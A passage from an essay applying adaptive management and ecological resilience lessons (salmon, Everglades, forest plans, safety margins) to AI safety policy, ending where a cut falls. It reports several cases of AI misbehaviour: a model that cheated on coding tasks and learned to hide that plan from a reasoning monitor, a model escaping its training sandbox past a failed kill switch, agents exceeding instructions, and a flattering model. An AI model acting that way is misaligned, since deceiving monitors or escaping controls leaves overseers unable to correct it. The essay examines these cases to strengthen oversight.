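A narrower sample of the literature shows a similar pattern. Of 187 papers from 2009 that mentioned adaptive management of natural resources, 15 reported using it. Nine of those reported success and one reported failure, but people whose programme never started have little to publish. None of the 15 compared its results with what ordinary management would have achieved. The counts therefore support the claim that most planned programmes stall, but they are weak evidence of how much the others gained.

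### Walters's four obstacles

In seven of the stalled cases, agencies had a simple first model and then spent years funding data collection and more detailed models. At one workshop, an agency representative called the working versions "toy models" that "real models" should eventually replace. Walters thought this hope was mistaken, partly because models that fit the past equally well can make different predictions about the future. Suppose managers want to know how long a flood must last to kill the trees that have invaded a riverbank since a dam was built. The record may contain one huge flood that killed most of the plants and one short flood that did little. Two such points are too few to draw a reliable curve, and studying how roots and leaves respond to being under water will not supply the missing ones. Managers could get them directly by flooding different stretches of bank for different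 periods.

Small pilot studies can also be a poor substitute for large-scale experiments. Walters and Ray Hilborn proposed less fishing for sockeye salmon throughout Canada's Fraser River, to find out whether the stocks would rebuild. Government biologists offered instead to change the number of spawning fish at one or a few sites, which would have cost the fishery much less. But that trial could not have tested whether salmon would recolonise the river's many empty spawning sites, because this might happen only if numbers rose across the whole river.

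Cost and ecological risk are the second obstacle. On the Hudson River in New York, nuclear power plants draw in fish larvae with their cooling water. If the plants shut down for refuelling in the same years, larval deaths would alternate between high and low, and biologists could look for an effect of those deaths on fish numbers. The experiment would cost several million dollars a year. Cutting hatchery releases in British Columbia as an experiment could cost between $10 million and $100 million a year in lost catches.

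The benefits arrive late because fish and bird populations often take a decade or two to respond fully. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives late benefits little weight. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, $10 million of benefit in twenty years counts as about $5.5 million today, and at 7 per cent, about $2.6 million. Walters accepted that some experiments would cost too much. For instance, to learn whether fishing or the environment drives the swings in Pacific halibut numbers, managers would have to let heavy fishing continue while the stock was falling. But he thought most objections about cost and risk were excuses for delay.

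The third obstacle is self-interest. Officials often believe that admitting uncertainty will damage their credibility, so they present policies as sure to work. Scientists argue that the process they study is essential and ask for money to study it further. Delay is often rational for politicians and senior officials, because an experiment brings immediate complaints and possible embarrassment, whereas if they wait, the problem may go away or someone else may have to decide.

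Walters's main example was the Columbia River, in the north-western United States. Dam operators there released more water in spring to carry young salmon to the sea faster, which cost more than $40 million a year in lost electricity. Nobody knew whether it helped, and conditions at sea, hatchery practices and habitat were changing too. Operators could have alternated high and ordinary flows in a planned sequence, which would have cost less and taught them more. Agencies had been planning adaptive management on the Columbia for over a decade without carrying it out.

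The fourth obstacle was resistance from conservation interests. Walters often found power companies and other water users fairly flexible, while groups defending different parts of nature would not compromise. Below Libby Dam on the Kootenai River, steady cold water supports a valuable rainbow trout fishery, but the endangered white sturgeon seems to need the spring floods that the dam removed. Walters warned that a moderate flood, intended as a compromise, could be large enough to spoil trout spawning but too small to help the sturgeon. On the Great Barrier Reef, environmental groups bitterly opposed the fishing experiment. They wanted more reefs closed and argued that computer models could evaluate the effects of fishing.

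### Nine pathologies

By 2007 Walters attributed most of the failures to too little money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a lack of people willing to do the hard work of planning and running a programme. In 2011 the ecologists Craig Allen and Lance Gunderson published a longer list of nine "pathologies". Several match Walters's points, including the difficulty of experiments, decision-makers who avoid risk, a lack of leadership, and a preference for planning over action.

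The rest of their list concerns how a programme is run. Managers may leave out the people a decision affects, follow a standard recipe that does not suit the place, study and discuss without ever acting, or learn something without changing the policy. They may also suppress surprises, which matters most for failures that nobody listed, because even a programme with excellent monitoring can lose an unexpected result if somebody decides it is an error or an embarrassment.

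Most of these faults would damage any kind of management. In *Governing for Learning*, Fred Johnson, who worked on the duck programme, and William Pine object that critiques of this sort describe the failures well but do not explain the incentives behind them. They argue that agencies reward consistency and following procedure. Over time, agencies promote cautious people, who then have good reasons to avoid a programme designed to reveal their mistakes. On this view, replacing a timid manager will achieve little if the successor faces the same incentives.

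### The Everglades

Around 1990, Walters, Gunderson, Holling and others ran a planning exercise for the Everglades, the Florida marsh where cattail had replaced sawgrass in places. They worked with scientists and managers to build a computer model of the marsh and used it to screen water management options. One question was why wading bird numbers had fallen so far. Drainage and changes in water management could explain the decline, but so could damage to the estuary at the edge of the marsh, or better nesting places along the Atlantic coast that drew the birds away.

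The exercise changed how participants understood the marsh and influenced later plans to restore it. The obvious next step was to vary the flow of water and see which explanation fit the results. That did not happen, and in 1997 Walters still reported that experimental planning in the Everglades had floundered.

Gunderson later attributed this to three barriers, which *Adaptive Management in River Restoration* (Levine, 2004) summarises as inflexible social systems, an ecosystem with little resilience left, and the technical difficulty of designing experiments. The snail kite, a rare bird of prey, had become abundant in one of the artificial pools. The endangered Cape Sable sparrow nested on ground that natural floods would once have kept unsuitable. A trial that restored those floods might have harmed either bird, and neither had enough other habitat to make failure tolerable. More fresh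 water could also have killed coastal seagrass and released the mud it held in place, which would probably have drifted into Florida Bay.

The parties had little flexibility. Several agencies had overlapping duties, and in 1988 the federal government had sued Florida's water managers over pollution. An experiment requires someone to accept a temporary loss, and any party that accepted one risked making it permanent.

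Lack of knowledge was not the main difficulty. Westgate and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists had published about 1,500 articles on the Everglades by 2000, and a later search found more than 700 others. Gunderson's explanation implies that managers most need to understand an ecosystem when it has lost its resilience, which is also when experiments are riskiest.

### The Northwest Forest Plan

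The Northwest Forest Plan began with much better conditions on paper. The Clinton administration adopted it in 1994 to settle a conflict over logging and the northern spotted owl on 24 million acres of federal forest in Washington, Oregon and California. Nearly 80 per cent of the area went into reserves or already had protection. The planners knew their rules might be wrong, so they also set aside ten Adaptive Management Areas, covering 1.5 million acres, where foresters could test alternatives.

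Stankey, Bormann and colleagues (2003), in *Adaptive Management and the Northwest Forest Plan*, interviewed 50 people, most of them directly involved. They found that the coordinators, one for each adaptive management area, were enthusiastic but had received no training and had no support staff. Most coordinators had started nearly full-time and now estimated that they spent 20 to 25 per cent of their hours on the job. Much of the money disappeared in 1998, and the research station then stopped funding the scientists it had assigned to the areas. A regional office had deliberately issued no instructions so that local staff would be free to try their own ideas, but it did not tell them why, and they took the silence as a lack of interest.

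In one area, a researcher wanted to compare ways of thinning trees along streams to encourage old-growth conditions. Fishery biologists and regulators opposed the study unless the researcher could show that it would not harm salmon. An experiment is meant to find out what happens, so nobody can prove in advance that it is harmless. Stankey and colleagues call this a catch-22. No one had to prove that the existing rules were safe, though they might have been harming salmon too.

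The law only partly explains why the programmes stalled. Official guidance allowed departures from the standard rules inside the ten areas, under certain conditions, but few people used this freedom. Some staff said their agencies had always been adaptive, so they had nothing to change. Stankey and colleagues found two large experiments under way. One covered 57,000 acres but had no control area. The other compared three ways of managing roads, plantations and streams, and repeated each on four randomly chosen areas of about 1,300 acres.

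Bormann, Haynes and Martin (2007), in *Adaptive management of forest ecosystems*, later judged the plan as a whole more favourably. They concluded from ten years of experience that formal adaptive steps and a commitment to monitoring had worked better than allocating land to special areas. That makes sense, because permission to experiment there does not give anyone the time, money or obligation to do so.

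In July 2024 the Northwest Forest Plan Amendment Federal Advisory Committee (2024) was still recommending that the government remove barriers to adaptive management. The areas may now lose most of their special status. The U.S. Forest Service has proposed an amendment that would put them, with some exceptions, under the same rules as "matrix" land, the ordinary forest outside the reserves. According to Jefferson Public Radio (2025), the agency has since decided to revise the proposal and promised a new draft for autumn 2026.

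### Promises of no surprises

Adaptive management requires managers to change the rules when they learn something, which is a serious problem for anyone who has to invest under them. Under the US Endangered Species Act, a landowner whose logging or building would harm a protected species can get a permit by agreeing to a habitat conservation plan, which often runs for decades. In 1994 the Clinton administration promised "No Surprises" to landowners who signed one, and in 1998 it made the promise a regulation.

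The regulation distinguishes two kinds of event. "Changed circumstances" are those that the parties could reasonably anticipate and plan for, such as a fire of a certain size, and the landowner must carry out the plan's response to them. All other events are "unforeseen circumstances", for which the government cannot demand more land, water or money, or further limits on land use, without the landowner's consent. It can take extra measures at public expense, and as a last resort it can revoke a permit if keeping it in force would threaten a species' survival.

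Suppose a timber company agrees to protect the trees around owl nests for fifty years, under a plan that covers fire and storms. In the twentieth year, a new disease starts killing owls, and biologists conclude that the survivors need twice as much forest. The company owes nothing more, so either the public pays for the extra forest or the owls don't get it. The plan is like a risk register that also determines who bears the losses from risks it doesn't list.

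Without the promise, a landowner who protected habitat voluntarily might face further demands later, and could avoid them by clearing the land before any owls arrived. Far more landowners signed plans after 1994 than before. But the promise moves the cost of ecological surprise to agencies that may have no money for it, and it gives landowners little reason to look for new problems. A partial solution is to write the adjustments into the plan. If the plan requires wider buffers whenever surveys find fewer than a stated number of nests, the landowner knows the worst case and must widen the buffers even if nobody had listed the cause.

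Lawyers have made nearly the opposite complaint, that government agencies can avoid making a decision now by promising to adapt later. In 2007 a federal court in California rejected such a plan. The US Fish and Wildlife Service had approved operating two large water projects partly because a working group would watch for danger to the delta smelt, a small protected fish, and recommend changes to the pumping. The plan did not specify when anyone would have to act. The court accepted that an agency may manage adaptively but held that it must set definite, enforceable standards.

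One practitioner Levine interviewed about ten river restoration projects described adaptive management as an "excuse for failure". Using it that way is a misuse of the idea. The National Academies' *Adaptive Management for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) describes a method for supporting action before "enough" is known, which rules out waiting until it is. But a loose definition makes the misuse easy, and an outsider may need years to tell whether a programme is making slow progress or doing nothing.

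### Whether the record condemns the method

Walters answered complaints about the cost of experiments by asking what the existing policy would cost. On the Hudson, environmental groups wanted the power authority to build cooling towers, at up to $1 billion. At that price, even a 10 per cent chance that a court or legislature will order the towers gives the existing policy an expected cost of $100 million. An experiment with coordinated refuelling that cost $5 million a year for ten years would come to $50 million, half as much.

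The comparison is incomplete, because an experiment does not remove the risk of an order. If q is the chance that the authority must still build the towers afterwards, the experiment is cheaper only when

50 + 1,000q < 100

so it has to bring the risk below 5 per cent. The results might do that by showing that the plants do little harm. They might also show more harm than anyone expected and make an order more likely. Walters acknowledged that cooperation is a gamble for industry, and that there is no simple, objective way to decide whether 10 per cent is the right figure. The argument shows that doing nothing has a price, but not that experimenting is always cheaper.

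Westgate and colleagues reply that a small but growing number of projects have applied the method well to complex problems, and that no alternative is clearly better. They mention biologists who tried to re-establish the hihi, a rare New Zealand bird, and learned something useful even though their first attempt failed. The growth is hard to interpret because 84 per cent of the articles in the review came from the last ten years or so that it covered, so the number of successful projects would have risen even if the success rate had stayed the same.

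A third reply is that people have used adaptive management on the wrong problems. *Adaptive management for a turbulent future* (Allen, Fontaine and colleagues, 2011) restricts it to cases where uncertainty and controllability are both high. *Deconstructing Adaptive Management* (Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai) proposes explicit criteria for deciding when it fits. Johnson and Pine list questions to ask before a programme starts. Does the decision recur? Does the manager have the legal authority to make it? Can the parties agree on measurable objectives, and can scientists build plausible models of what each action would do? Can monitoring show which model was right, and can the decision then change? If any answer is no, they recommend a different method.

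This is probably right, and it would have excluded the Everglades around 1990. It works as a defence only if managers ask the questions beforehand, since anyone can call a problem unsuitable after the programme has failed. It also limits what the method can offer against unlisted failures. Johnson and Pine say other approaches are better when uncertainty is "deep", meaning people do not know what they do not know.

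### What the programmes that ran had in common

Walters noticed that most of the experiments under way in the 1990s had a single lead agency and a few dedicated people who kept them going. The table compares five programmes on these two features and on how easily managers could undo a trial.

| Programme | Who could order the change | Could managers undo it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US duck seasons | One federal agency | Yes, the next year | Has run since 1995, with little variation |
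| Glen Canyon floods | One agency runs the dam | A flood ends in days, though some effects last years | Repeated floods since 1996 |
| Columbia River spring flows | Several agencies | Yes, the next spring | Higher flows, but no planned comparison |
| Everglades water flows | Several agencies | Not if a rare species died out | No experiment by 1997 |
| Northwest Forest Plan areas | Two land agencies, subject to regulators | Not for decades, once old trees were felled | Two large experiments by 2003 |

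Clear authority seems to matter more than reversibility. Operators could have changed the Columbia's flows from one year to the next, but no single body could insist on a planned sequence. Glen Canyon, like the Everglades, had an endangered species and many competing interests, but one agency could open the dam's gates. Five cases with known outcomes cannot prove this, and nobody appears to have tested it on programmes whose outcomes were still unknown.

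Laws and public meetings do not guarantee that anyone will pay for monitoring. California had a legal duty to evaluate its marine protected areas adaptively, and many people helped choose the sites. But according to Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, there was little commitment to the monitoring needed to tell whether any of the areas did any good. On the Missouri River, Congress authorised a committee that represented every interest, and independent scientific review built some trust, but some members still worked outside the committee to limit what the recovery programme could do.

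One way to reduce the cost of an experiment is to attach it to work already under way. Westgate and colleagues describe a study of logging methods, with replicated treatments, that researchers built around normal timber harvests. The duck programme had the same advantage, because the government had to set a hunting season every year anyway.

Programmes also need somebody whose job is to get from the plan to the first action. Johnson and Pine call this person a decision analyst and want agencies to make it a formal post, because researchers in the role may promote the policy they prefer. They also want each programme to keep a record of its objectives, models, actions, results and reasons for any change, updated every cycle. Staff can leave before fish populations respond, so the person who reads the results may never have met the person who made the prediction.

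## Safeguards that do not depend on foreseeing the failure

Ecologists also recommend safeguards that need neither a finished experiment nor a correct list of dangers. They advise managers to leave wide safety margins, prefer reversible policies, keep a variety of species and methods, limit how far damage can spread, invite outside review, and let many people order a stop. These measures use resources every year but help only when something goes wrong.

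### General and specified resilience

Specified resilience is the ability of one part of a system to withstand one kind of shock, as when a pine forest survives drought. General resilience is the whole system's ability to cope with shocks of any kind, including new ones. *Resilience Thinking* (2010), by Carl Folke and colleagues, discusses both and warns that managers who concentrate on particular shocks may weaken a system against others.

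Sometimes the conflict is over money. Suppose a company can train its response team as specialists, who cope with 90 per cent of listed failures but only 10 per cent of unlisted ones, or as generalists, who cope with 60 per cent of both. (The numbers are invented.) If a share u of failures is unlisted, specialists do better only when

0.9(1 − u) + 0.1u > 0.6

so u has to be below 37.5 per cent. A company that counts only the failures on its register will put u at zero and always choose specialists.

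A safeguard against a named failure can weaken a more general safeguard. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks, where it learned to cheat. A second model could catch much of the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning, which often stated the plan openly. When the researchers penalised the first model for such reasoning, light pressure improved its behaviour, but under heavier pressure it kept cheating and stopped writing the plan down. Readable reasoning can reveal misbehaviour that nobody has listed, so Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning, even if the model then behaves somewhat worse.

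Thrush, Lewis and colleagues observe that marine management has succeeded against some important threats by dealing with each one separately. The unintended consequences often came from interactions and cumulative effects that this approach overlooked.

Carpenter, Folke and colleagues (2009), in *Resilience*, give one reason planners favour named shocks. People tend to emphasise the parts of a problem they can compute, neglect the rest, and then stop asking questions about what they neglected. An AI developer can measure how often a model helps with a dangerous chemistry question, but has no formula for how a year of daily use will change its customers' habits. Carpenter and colleagues suggest consulting people with a wide range of perspectives, being open about conflicting views, and encouraging a diversity of models. These remedies don't make such effects computable, but they make it harder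 to forget that the analysis has left them out.

### Margins wider than the formal analysis

Doak and colleagues, who surveyed field ecologists about surprises, concluded that managers should leave wider margins than a formal analysis suggests. *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston and colleagues, 2011) estimates how much wider for 17 fish stocks off the west coast of the United States. The assessments' own calculations implied a typical error of about 18 per cent in the size of a stock, but estimates for the same stock varied by about 37 per cent across successive assessments. Scientists had changed their models and assumptions between assessments, and the calculated error did not cover those changes.

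If errors follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a manager can turn them into a margin:

allowed catch = estimated limit × e^(−zσ)

Here σ is the typical error, and z depends on the chance of overfishing that the manager will accept. The table shows how far below the estimated limit the catch must be.

| Accepted chance of overfishing | Cut if the error is 18% | Cut if the error is 37% |
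|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 9% |
| 25% | 11% | 22% |
| 5% | 26% | 46% |

A manager who wants to limit the chance of overfishing to 5 per cent and relies on the smaller estimate of error will cut the catch by 26 per cent. If the larger estimate is correct, the real chance is about 21 per cent. Even the larger estimate, 37 per cent, is probably too low, because successive assessments share data and methods and can all be wrong in the same direction.

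In the bottom row, the margin requires fishers to give up nearly half of a catch that might have been safe. But it protects against errors whose causes nobody has identified, because its size is based on how wrong past estimates turned out to be.

AI developers who sign the EU Code could calculate its safety margin in a similar way. They would compare what their tests showed a model could do at release with what outsiders later got it to do, then tighten their thresholds by the typical gap. New models may differ from old ones more than this year's hake differ from last year's, so the gap would again be the minimum margin.

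### Policies that people can reverse

Filbee-Dexter and colleagues recommend policies that managers can easily reverse or modify if early results contradict their expectations. Reversing a policy does not always reverse its effects, as with phosphorus in the lake equation. Software has the same problem. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

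CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once. It has since released such updates in stages, so that a fault shows up on a few machines before it reaches the rest. AI developers use staged access similarly. In late 2026, Anthropic restricted its own employees' use of a new frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

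Staged access reduces the harm from an unlisted failure but also delays its discovery. Suppose a failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 conversations a day will produce a case about every ten days. A full release with 100 million conversations a day will probably get the failure noticed on the first day, but will also expose about a thousand people to it. Too much precaution can prevent learning altogether. Outside researchers discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which they could do because OpenAI sold that service.

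Rollback means restoring an earlier version. OpenAI could do this within about a day when GPT-4o began flattering people, because the model ran on computers the company controlled. Rollback becomes harder once people depend on a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. A developer can also make rollback harder by guaranteeing a business customer an unchanged model for years, a promise similar to the "No Surprises" promise to American landowners.

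A developer cannot roll back a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make it work), because anyone may have a copy. The European Commission can request that a provider recall a model, but the provider cannot delete copies from other people's computers.

The value of keeping a model recallable can be estimated without naming any failure. Suppose hosting a model is worth 90 units to society and publishing its weights is worth 100. A serious failure has probability p. It costs 50 if the developer can withdraw the model and 600 if copies keep running. Hosting is better when

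90 − 50p > 100 − 600p

or p is above 1.8 per cent. The inputs are invented, and people who disagree about open weights would dispute all of them. In particular, the value of publishing should include what outsiders learn. Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in small open models that they could take apart, and a hosted service rarely allows that. A developer could get some of both benefits by hosting a model for several months before publishing its weights.

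### Diversity and modularity

Several hundred populations of sockeye salmon spawn in the rivers and lakes around Bristol Bay, Alaska. A warm spring or a dry summer suits some of them and harms others. Schindler and colleagues (2010), in *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species*, estimated from fifty years of records that if all the salmon belonged to one population, the total run would vary more than twice as much and managers would have to close the fishery about ten times as often.

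The arithmetic is the same as for an investor's portfolio. If n populations each have variance s², and every pair has correlation c, then

variance of the average = s² × [c + (1 − c) ÷ n]

With 100 unrelated populations, c is zero and the variance falls to a hundredth of s². If c is 0.3, the variance cannot fall below 0.3 times s², however many populations there are. Having many populations therefore gives limited protection unless they also respond differently to the same conditions.

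Adding AI monitors helps less when they share a blind spot. Suppose a company has three monitors, each of which misses 10 per cent of misbehaviour. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same case only one time in a thousand. But if all three read only the model's written reasoning, and 5 per cent of misbehaviour never appears there, together they will miss slightly more than 5 per cent, even if their other errors are independent. A fourth monitor of the same kind would hardly help. One that checked the model's internal activity or the commands it ran might catch some of what the others miss.

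Diversity has drawbacks too. Bristol Bay's managers have to count fish in many rivers, and a company with several kinds of monitor needs experts in each. The least reliable supplier or method may also lower average performance in ordinary years.

Modularity, or dividing a system into loosely connected parts, limits how far damage spreads. Gilarranz and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact in experimental metapopulations*. They kept springtails, tiny soil animals, in clusters of containers, with many links within each cluster and few between them. When they disturbed one container, the clustering limited how far the damage spread. In a computer model of the same system, modular networks held fewer animals overall when there was no disturbance, because the animals could not move as freely. When there was a local disturbance, limiting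 its spread made up for that loss.

For an AI agent, modularity means a sandbox, separate passwords for separate systems, and access only to what the task needs. These limits apply whatever makes the agent misbehave. They also make the agent less useful, because it works more slowly if it must ask before opening each database. Compartments help less if they share a weakness. If ten sandboxes have the same gap in their network filters, a way out of one would probably work on the others.

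### Outside reviewers

In 1986 an association of inshore fishers in Newfoundland commissioned biologists at Memorial University to review the government's assessments of northern cod. The biologists concluded that the government had been overestimating the stock. But they had no power over the quota, and the fishery stayed open for six more years.

Anthropic has given outside evaluators more access than usual. Johnson reports that staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. METR tests what AI systems can do on their own, SecureBio works on biological threats, and Accenture is a consulting firm. This access addresses a weakness of ordinary audits, in which outsiders see too little of the model.

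Evaluators may still hesitate to criticise a company that chose them and can end the arrangement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. A legal requirement would make it harder for a company to dismiss evaluators who found something embarrassing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports all three measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), though it is otherwise critical of the essay.

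### Authority to stop the process

Filbee-Dexter and colleagues also want many people to be able to respond when an ecosystem behaves unexpectedly. Their model is the cord on Toyota's assembly lines. Any worker who sees a problem that threatens the line's performance can pull the cord, and has a duty to. This brings help quickly, and the line stops if the workers cannot fix the problem in time.

The cord works partly through numbers. Suppose each of 50 testers has only a 5 per cent chance of recognising that a new model has something seriously wrong with it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one does is

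1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

If a majority had to agree, the same testers would almost never stop a release. But if each tester also has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, about 40 per cent of sound releases will face at least one. A company can tolerate this only if each alarm causes little disruption. An alarm could, for instance, trigger a one-day investigation by people outside the product team, who would then decide whether to delay the launch.

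Staff also need to believe that nobody will punish them. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious dangers, which helps them raise an alarm but gives them no power to stop anything. In 2025, OpenAI released its flattering model even though testers were uneasy about it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay was a better outcome, but managers still made the decision and could have decided otherwise.

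These safeguards also have to work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a kill switch failed when an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment that September.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their most advanced work in the second half of 2026. Heath (2026) reported the earliest of these pauses in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, and OpenAI explained it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

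| When | What stopped | Why | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's frontier training | An unreleased model escaped its sandbox, and early evidence suggested that another might have critical hacking ability | Stronger security, monitoring and alignment |
| September | Training of OpenAI's most advanced models | Agents exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites | Confidence in additional safeguards |
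| September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns | Meeting the company's safety bar |
| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | No incident | January at the earliest, and later if safety and security are not good enough |

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Anthropic's pause is the most relevant to unlisted failures, because the company did not wait for something to go wrong. Amodei explained that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). None of the conditions in the table is precise enough for an outsider to check.

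At the same time, Anthropic also announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. It will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to research how to make future models more capable. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to working on alignment and related problems, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

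Those employees could serve as a reserve, which ecologists also count as a source of general resilience. A reserve needs slack, as a standard formula for queues shows. If incidents arrive at random, investigations vary in length, and a team is busy for a share u of its time, then

average wait before an investigation starts = u ÷ (1 − u) × average length of an investigation

When investigations take two days, a team that is busy half the time starts on a new incident after an average of two days. The average wait rises to 18 days if the team is busy 90 per cent of the time, and to 38 days at 95 per cent. If Anthropic's 100 people are fully occupied with planned projects, they will improve safety against the dangers those projects address, but they are a reserve for other dangers only if managers can interrupt them.

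Critics concentrated on how little time the measures would gain. The table gives their estimates.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
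| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Cap of 15% on computing for capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion" | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The six-week delay shrinks to a few days because research on better methods continues, and pretraining will benefit from what researchers have found by the time it starts in January. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the delay. Gould and Bostock (2026) argue in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that waiting periods have a modest effect for a similar reason, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only a little worse. They used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their results do not independently confirm its forecasts. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have auditors verify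 what share of its computing power each company uses to make AI more capable, and then limit that share. They call their figure a rough estimate and expect even a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover.

Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Both descriptions can be right, because a six-week pause may lose Anthropic a good part of its lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. That is a strong argument for rules that bind every company. A commenter on the same post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway, and outsiders cannot tell.

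The estimates also omit what people do with the time. A model of AI progress can estimate how many days will pass before a capability arrives, but not how many flaws 100 extra people might find in six weeks. Carpenter and colleagues warned about this kind of neglect. The omission alone does not justify the pause, because a company could defend any token measure by claiming benefits that nobody can compute. Anthropic could answer this objection by publishing what it found and fixed before January.

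Some critics think the policy is wrong in direction as well as size. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car instead of slowing down. Amodei rejects a full stop because it would forgo great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. They disagree partly about whether the hazard is like a cliff edge, where a slower car still goes over, or a rough road, where a slower driver has more time to react. Nobody can determine which it is for failures that no one has conceived of. Most safeguards in ecology are suited to the second kind of hazard, because they assume that some of the system survives to recover.

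### Preparing to respond

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect what happens when prevention fails. In a diagram, Mengesha classes rollback, incident response, coordination between sectors and crisis management as improvised or underdeveloped. For example, existing policies have no explicit response to a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself, or to psychological harm that builds up in vulnerable users.

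The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The authority would compare the plans and might find, for example, that a hospital network expected a cloud company to shut down a rogue agent, while the cloud company expected the developer to do it.

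To discourage empty promises, participants could post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Good plans could earn lighter regulation or access to public computing. Mengesha thinks a useful version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, and could start in one country or among a few companies.

Organisations have little reason to build this capacity alone, because each pays for all of its own preparation but shares the benefit with everyone else. Uncertainty about how much preparation is needed makes the problem worse. Suppose a disaster happens unless total precaution reaches some threshold. If everyone knows the threshold is 150 units and the others have supplied 149, the last unit prevents the disaster. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more unit reduces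 the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point, so each organisation is tempted to hold back. Mengesha cites experiments with climate games in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was.

The registry builds on the idea of a risk register and shares part of its weakness, because somebody still has to think of the scenarios. Mengesha acknowledges that the library may be too narrow, that filed plans may create false confidence, and that organisations may describe responses they cannot carry out. The registry could still help with unlisted failures to the extent that they call for the same actions as listed ones, such as reaching the right engineer at night or cutting off an agent's access. The panel could test this by running exercises on scenarios it had kept out of the library.

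Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a broader case for institutional reform in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to be transformative, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a hospital that can run on paper for a week can get through a cyberattack by an AI agent, a faulty update or a power cut without its managers having to predict which will happen.

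*AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) also argues that restricting powerful AI to a few companies makes society more brittle, because it creates single points of failure. Having many independent models protects against a flaw in any one of them. This conflicts with the case for keeping models recallable, since a few hosted models are easier to withdraw. Which matters more depends on whether disaster is more likely to come from a widely shared flaw or from a dangerous ability that spreads.

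Resilience also depends on people surviving a failure and having time to adapt. If organisations adopt AI gradually, hospitals and regulators can learn from early failures. But if AI systems come to automate AI research, as the AI Futures Project expects, the largest shock might arrive before institutions have adapted to smaller ones. Mengesha accepts that prevention still deserves priority for existential risks. The argument for resilience is stronger for failures that are damaging but local.

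### Measuring resilience

Budgets for spare staff and backup systems are easy to cut because a safety team cannot show their benefit until a shock comes, whereas it can justify spending on cyberattack prevention by pointing to attacks it has blocked. The team can use indirect measures instead, such as the number of independent suppliers, the share of investigators' time that is free, and the hours it would take to restore an earlier model. Each measures one part of an organisation's ability to respond, and an organisation could score well on all of them and still respond badly.

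Exercises come closer to measuring the response itself. Around 2010, engineers at Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shut down the company's servers at random. Other engineers therefore had to build services that kept working when any server failed, whatever the cause. Netflix ran the program during working hours, when staff were available to deal with the consequences. An AI company could likewise withdraw a model from a small share of its traffic without warning the staff, then measure how long they took to notice and restore the service. Such tests cover only shocks that a company is willing to cause on purpose, and a company cannot safely stage a model's escape onto the open internet.

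## Treating AI releases as management experiments, and where the comparison fails

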